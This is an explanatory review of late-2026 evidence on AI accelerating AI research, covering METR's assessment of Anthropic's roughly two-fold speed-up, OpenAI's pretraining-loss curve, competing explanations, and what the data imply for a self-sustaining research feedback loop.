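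Past accuracy also doesn't help much in choosing between the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters from a 2022 tournament were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

In METR's pilot, the two groups' forecasts moved closer together when participants assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, from 20% to 20.5%. Assuming success on day-long research tasks made little difference to either group, since many participants already expected it by 2027. The experts thought a three-fold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of their peers agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some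 superforecasters were still much more doubtful under that condition, so the groups disagree about how much automated research would speed up progress as well as about when AI will be able to do it.

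## Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies keep records that may show how much AI has already sped up research. Some of these records became public in November and December 2026. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's records, and OpenAI and Anthropic published how well their successive models predict text. METR's researchers found faster progress in 2026 at both companies, and most disagreement since then has been about the cause.

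### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before and how much of the change is due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

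The team saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but it did not ask for or get a chance to try them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that one of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. A model can help with research for months before its public release, so a trend based on release dates would date some of the progress too late.

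Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say when it had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have drawn different conclusions from it. One Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation that was redacted. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) quotes the passage from METR's assessment, which labels the redacted words only as a factor other than AI.

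### How fast the scores rose

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with their growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent growth relative to earlier growth |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
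| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including evidence beyond AECI | About 2 times |

Under the main estimate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. Recent growth on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, which implies that earlier growth was about 15 points a year.

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers only the error in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes mostly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

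Such an assumption can determine whether progress appears to slow down or speed up. Suppose a model's success rate on a test rises from 50% to 70% in one year and from 70% to 85% in the next. The gain has fallen from 20 percentage points to 15. But the remaining tasks are probably harder, and on a logistic scale, a common way to allow for this, the two gains are almost equal. If the remaining tasks are even harder than this scale assumes, the second year's gain was larger. The low end of METR's range, 1.1, would mean there was hardly any acceleration.

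Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

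### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The 80% applies only to the pace in October 2026, because METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

As with hardware and algorithms, the fair way to divide a doubling between AI and everything else is by logarithms. AI then contributes 2^0.8, or about 1.7-fold, and everything else about 1.15-fold. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives 1.7.

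The interviews support a large role for AI but don't establish its exact share. One researcher told METR that staff had often left ideas untested when the coding would take a day or two, and that they now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls in October, the average estimate among staff was that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

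METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the other figures suggest that a 12-fold uplift is too high. Under Greenblatt's formula from the discussion of staff surveys, it would make overall progress nearly three times as fast, while progress 1.7 times as fast would need only about a fourfold uplift. METR's data may also lag behind changes in productivity. If researchers became much more productive in September, the models they improved would not have appeared in the data by October.

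METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR had not observed strong diminishing returns either. But the evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and a shortage of good judgement about which experiments to try may limit a company sooner than a shortage of code.

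### Anthropic's two-fold threshold

A doubling in the pace of progress matters in particular to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the two conditions for meeting it. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI's automation of research caused the speedup, rather than extra compute or other inputs.

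In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

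METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Shortly before METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the two-fold threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already passed it.

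Cotra's conclusion is reasonable but depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow during METR's baseline period, it could have doubled by METR's measure and still be below the policy's threshold.

### More chips for experiments

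METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but Anthropic may still have given its researchers more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had a strong reason to, because if AI lets researchers prepare twice as many experiments, the company needs about twice as much compute to run them.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, and labour deserves 55% of the credit. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives this division of a two-fold speed-up:

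| Cause | Share of the acceleration | Effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|
| AI's direct help to researchers | 44% | 1.36-fold |
| Extra compute for experiments | 36% | 1.28-fold |
| Everything else | 20% | 1.15-fold |

The second row is the weak point because Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do, not from Anthropic's records. If AI doubled researchers' productivity but Anthropic gave them only 40% more compute than they would otherwise have had, AI's direct share would be 57%. That share would fall below half only if compute had risen by at least two-thirds. Only growth beyond the old trend counts toward that increase, since Anthropic was already adding chips when progress was slower.

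Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives evidence on both sides. One researcher METR interviewed felt limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code, as one would expect if compute had become the scarce input. But Tadepalli's result assumes the price of additional compute stays constant. A company that has to outbid others for chips, or take them from paying customers, will add less compute, and AI will deserve more of the credit for the acceleration.

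The two estimates also apply to different questions. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made them more useful, then without AI it would have lost the progress from both the extra chips and AI's direct help, and METR's 80% could be right. But only the direct help matters for predicting what AI could do with a fixed stock of chips. By Tadepalli's figures, that help makes progress 1.36 times as fast, which is much less than a doubling.

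### Reinforcement learning, a year later

Another explanation is that Anthropic caught up with a method that OpenAI had used first. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed this in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's assessment appeared. The industry's best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but that acceleration was at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024. They accelerated by about the same amount in late 2025, on both the public ECI and AECI.

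OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have doubled their pace once, at different times. Nobody attributed OpenAI's change to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's change should have a different cause, when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could have caused both.

This explanation fits the start of the acceleration well, and METR suspects that other factors mattered a great deal in late 2025. It also casts some doubt on the view that AI caused the acceleration, because OpenAI's staff had capable coding agents too. If the agents were enough to double a company's pace, the growth in OpenAI's ability scores should have sped up a second time.

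The explanation is less convincing for late 2026. A single change of method should raise the growth rate once and then leave it steady. From METR's graph, dprkay estimates that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. A second increase would need at least one more cause. But the error bars are very large, and dprkay accepts that the apparent bends in the graph may be noise.

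Tests that reinforcement learning does not target would help to distinguish between the explanations. WeirdML was the only measure in Epoch AI's study of the whole industry that showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not focused their training on the restricted conditions it tests. If progress in Anthropic's models has also sped up on tasks of that kind, better research is a more likely cause than more reinforcement learning.

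### A jump from a larger model

Progress can also look faster for a while if a company releases one unusually large model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers this possibility for Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to leaked information, belongs to a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic used more training compute than its trend would predict, progress might slow afterwards. The author also notes that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its own benchmarks, which would make the jump look bigger than it was.

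dprkay tested this idea by redrawing METR's graph with a one-time jump at Mythos Preview. The jump fitted the data quite well, but only if growth was also faster afterwards, at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Allowing ten weeks for Anthropic's researchers to get used to the new model raised the figure to 1.69. A jump could therefore explain part of METR's 1.9 but probably not all of it.

METR had better data than dprkay, including scores for newer unreleased models, and these made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. METR's finding on training compute also counts against a single jump. It is still unclear why Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. If training compute stayed on trend overall, dprkay reasons, Anthropic may have used less than the trend for the later Opus models, which would make the gap look larger.

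### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmarks become less useful as models approach perfect scores, and companies can train for them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that these models' intelligence comes mainly from training them to predict a very large body of text, so developers should track how badly each base model predicts text it has not seen. This measure is the pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity described earlier. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, despite their value to competitors, in the hope that companies would agree on shared safety limits.

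Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

This is surprising because loss normally gets harder to reduce. If each tripling of compute removes a tenth of the avoidable loss, and that loss starts at 0.40, the first tripling lowers it by 0.040, the second by 0.036 and the third by 0.032. A company that triples its compute every year should therefore see its curve flatten gently, but OpenAI's became much steeper.

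The pace of 2026 looks seven times as fast as the past mainly because the past average includes a stall. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a drop of 0.08 in at most about a year. The first of METR's lines takes more than three and a half years to fall that much. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The loss then fell quickly again, at perhaps twice the pace of the early drop.

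Some of the stall may be a measurement artefact. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. The newer tokens tend to be longer and therefore harder to predict, so without a correction the newer models would appear worse than they were. This would hide progress in 2024 but could not explain the fall in 2026 if all the recent models split text in the same way. Toby Ord has suggested that the way OpenAI measured the curve could explain its whole shape, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

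### Delayed research and unused chips

Even if the fall is real, AI may not have caused it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers another explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph, it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than its pretraining had been using, so it could scale up several times in quick succession.

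The timing fits this account. Spud and GPT-6.2 were five or six months apart, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for a few overlapping runs. An older model also supports the account. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. OpenAI could evidently reach that level a year earlier by using more compute, which suggests that part of the later improvement was overdue.

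gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, and on the public evidence nobody has beaten it. It predicts that the fall will slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare chips. OpenAI's unreleased model, which Cotra and colleagues left out of their fit, has a lower loss again, so the slowdown had not clearly begun by November. A fall that continued at the same rate through 2027 would be much harder to explain by a backlog.

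AI could also have helped OpenAI clear the backlog faster. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of better training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. But this possibility about the future doesn't mean that AI caused the drop in 2026.

### Anthropic's loss curve and what loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which shows loss falling over time for Anthropic's models as well. Outsiders can compare one Anthropic model with the next, but they can't use the two curves to tell which company is ahead unless both companies split text into tokens the same way and test on the same text.

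Kaplan's main reservation is that reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, doesn't affect loss. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but ability scores of 127 and 149. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, that 22-point gain is equivalent to using about 30 times as much training compute. A company that agreed to limit its models' loss could still use reinforcement learning to make them far more capable.

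AECI and loss complement each other. AECI reflects the effects of reinforcement learning but depends on the choice of benchmarks. Loss depends much less on that choice, and more reinforcement learning cannot improve it. If Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster in late 2025, nostalgebraist's explanation would be incomplete.

Kaplan also writes that better algorithms account for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that were the best in the world on release, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. This agrees with METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration. The high public estimates also affect historical estimates of algorithmic efficiency, because researchers who overestimate how fast a company's compute grew will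 underestimate how much its methods contributed.

However, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, since a company can keep its final training runs modest while using a lot of compute on the experiments that make them efficient. Tadepalli thinks METR overlooked this experimental compute, so Kaplan's article gives some support to both sides.

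### Code written and compute spent

Companies have also published figures on how much their staff use AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that by mid-2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a few percent in January 2025. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026.

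The share of code written by AI does not measure how much faster the work goes. An assistant that typed exactly what engineers would have typed could write all of the code and save them only the typing. The share is more useful when combined with the eight-fold rise in code merged per person. If AI wrote 80% of eight times the old amount, it wrote 6.4 times as much as a person used to, and the person still wrote 1.6 times as much as before. Most of AI's code therefore added to what people wrote instead of replacing it.

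Anthropic says that the eight-fold rise in code output is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, though it adds that it doesn't reward staff for lines of code. METR's doubling in the pace of model improvement is consistent with this caution, because code output rose about four times as much.

The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models rose 100-fold in six months, according to an OpenAI figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it started at 0.1%, for example, it is now 10% and can grow at most another ten-fold. After that, OpenAI could run more agents only by getting more chips or more efficient models.

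Spending on individual researchers' AI use has also grown quickly. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI graph that token use by researchers at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day. If OpenAI's real cost is a tenth of that, it spends about $750 a day on computing for each of these researchers. Four more doublings would raise that to $12,000 a day, and would take only five months at last summer's rate. So the growth in use will probably slow soon, even if each agent keeps getting better.

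These figures all measure inputs to research. They show that AI has become a large part of the work, which makes METR's 80% more believable. But a company could use 100 times as many agents and learn little more if most of them repeated one another's experiments.

### Why a doubling is not yet self-sustaining

METR's doubling fits both a single speed-up and a self-sustaining acceleration, which looked the same at first in the table of growth patterns. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra shows, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in the 12 months when its pace doubled. In a simple version of the arithmetic, if every further two years' worth doubled the pace again, the next doubling would take six months, the one after that three, and infinitely many would fit into a year. This assumes that later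 doublings need no more progress than the first, which nothing in METR's data shows.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) examines that assumption by dividing the loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought simulation, considers what METR's assessment adds to the evidence on each stage.

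The first stage looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because a moderate rise in ECI came with a large rise in the labour AI supplies. Davidson's view of the second stage changed only slightly. If more labour has already doubled the pace, chips are not as tight a bottleneck as some economists had claimed, but Davidson always found it more plausible that the bottleneck would appear later. Some algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case progress would slow if training compute stopped growing.

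The evidence on the third stage depends on one's view of the first. Part of the recent speed-up came from discoveries such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, which produced a lot of progress for the effort involved. People who doubt that AI has done much to speed up research must therefore believe that research effort brings higher returns than they had assumed, unless they also reject METR's finding that progress has become faster. But if Tadepalli is right that the extra effort came partly from chips, both stages could be weaker than they look.

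Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is likely to come much sooner than expected, and that an intelligence explosion afterwards is moderately more likely. Davidson's revision six days later stresses that many people had noticed only the first point. Lifland and colleagues moved in the same direction, and all of them now expect that in 2027 AI systems will become good enough at research for a company to prefer them to a team of the best human researchers working without AI, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, previously gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

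Such a system could still be part of a feedback loop that weakens. Suppose a company took 12 months to gain its last ten ECI points, and that gain raised its research labour by 60%. With Greenblatt's exponents and a fixed stock of chips, the extra labour would raise research effort by only 30%. The table shows how long the next ten points would take.

| Research needed for the next ten points | Fixed chips | 60% more chips |
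|---|---|---|
| 20% more than for the last ten | 11 months | 9 months |
| 40% more than for the last ten | 13 months | 10.5 months |

If a company's number of chips stays fixed, progress speeds up in the first row and slows down in the second, and only the first could be self-sustaining. If the company adds chips, progress speeds up in both rows. Anthropic was adding chips throughout the period METR studied, so its faster progress is consistent with either row.
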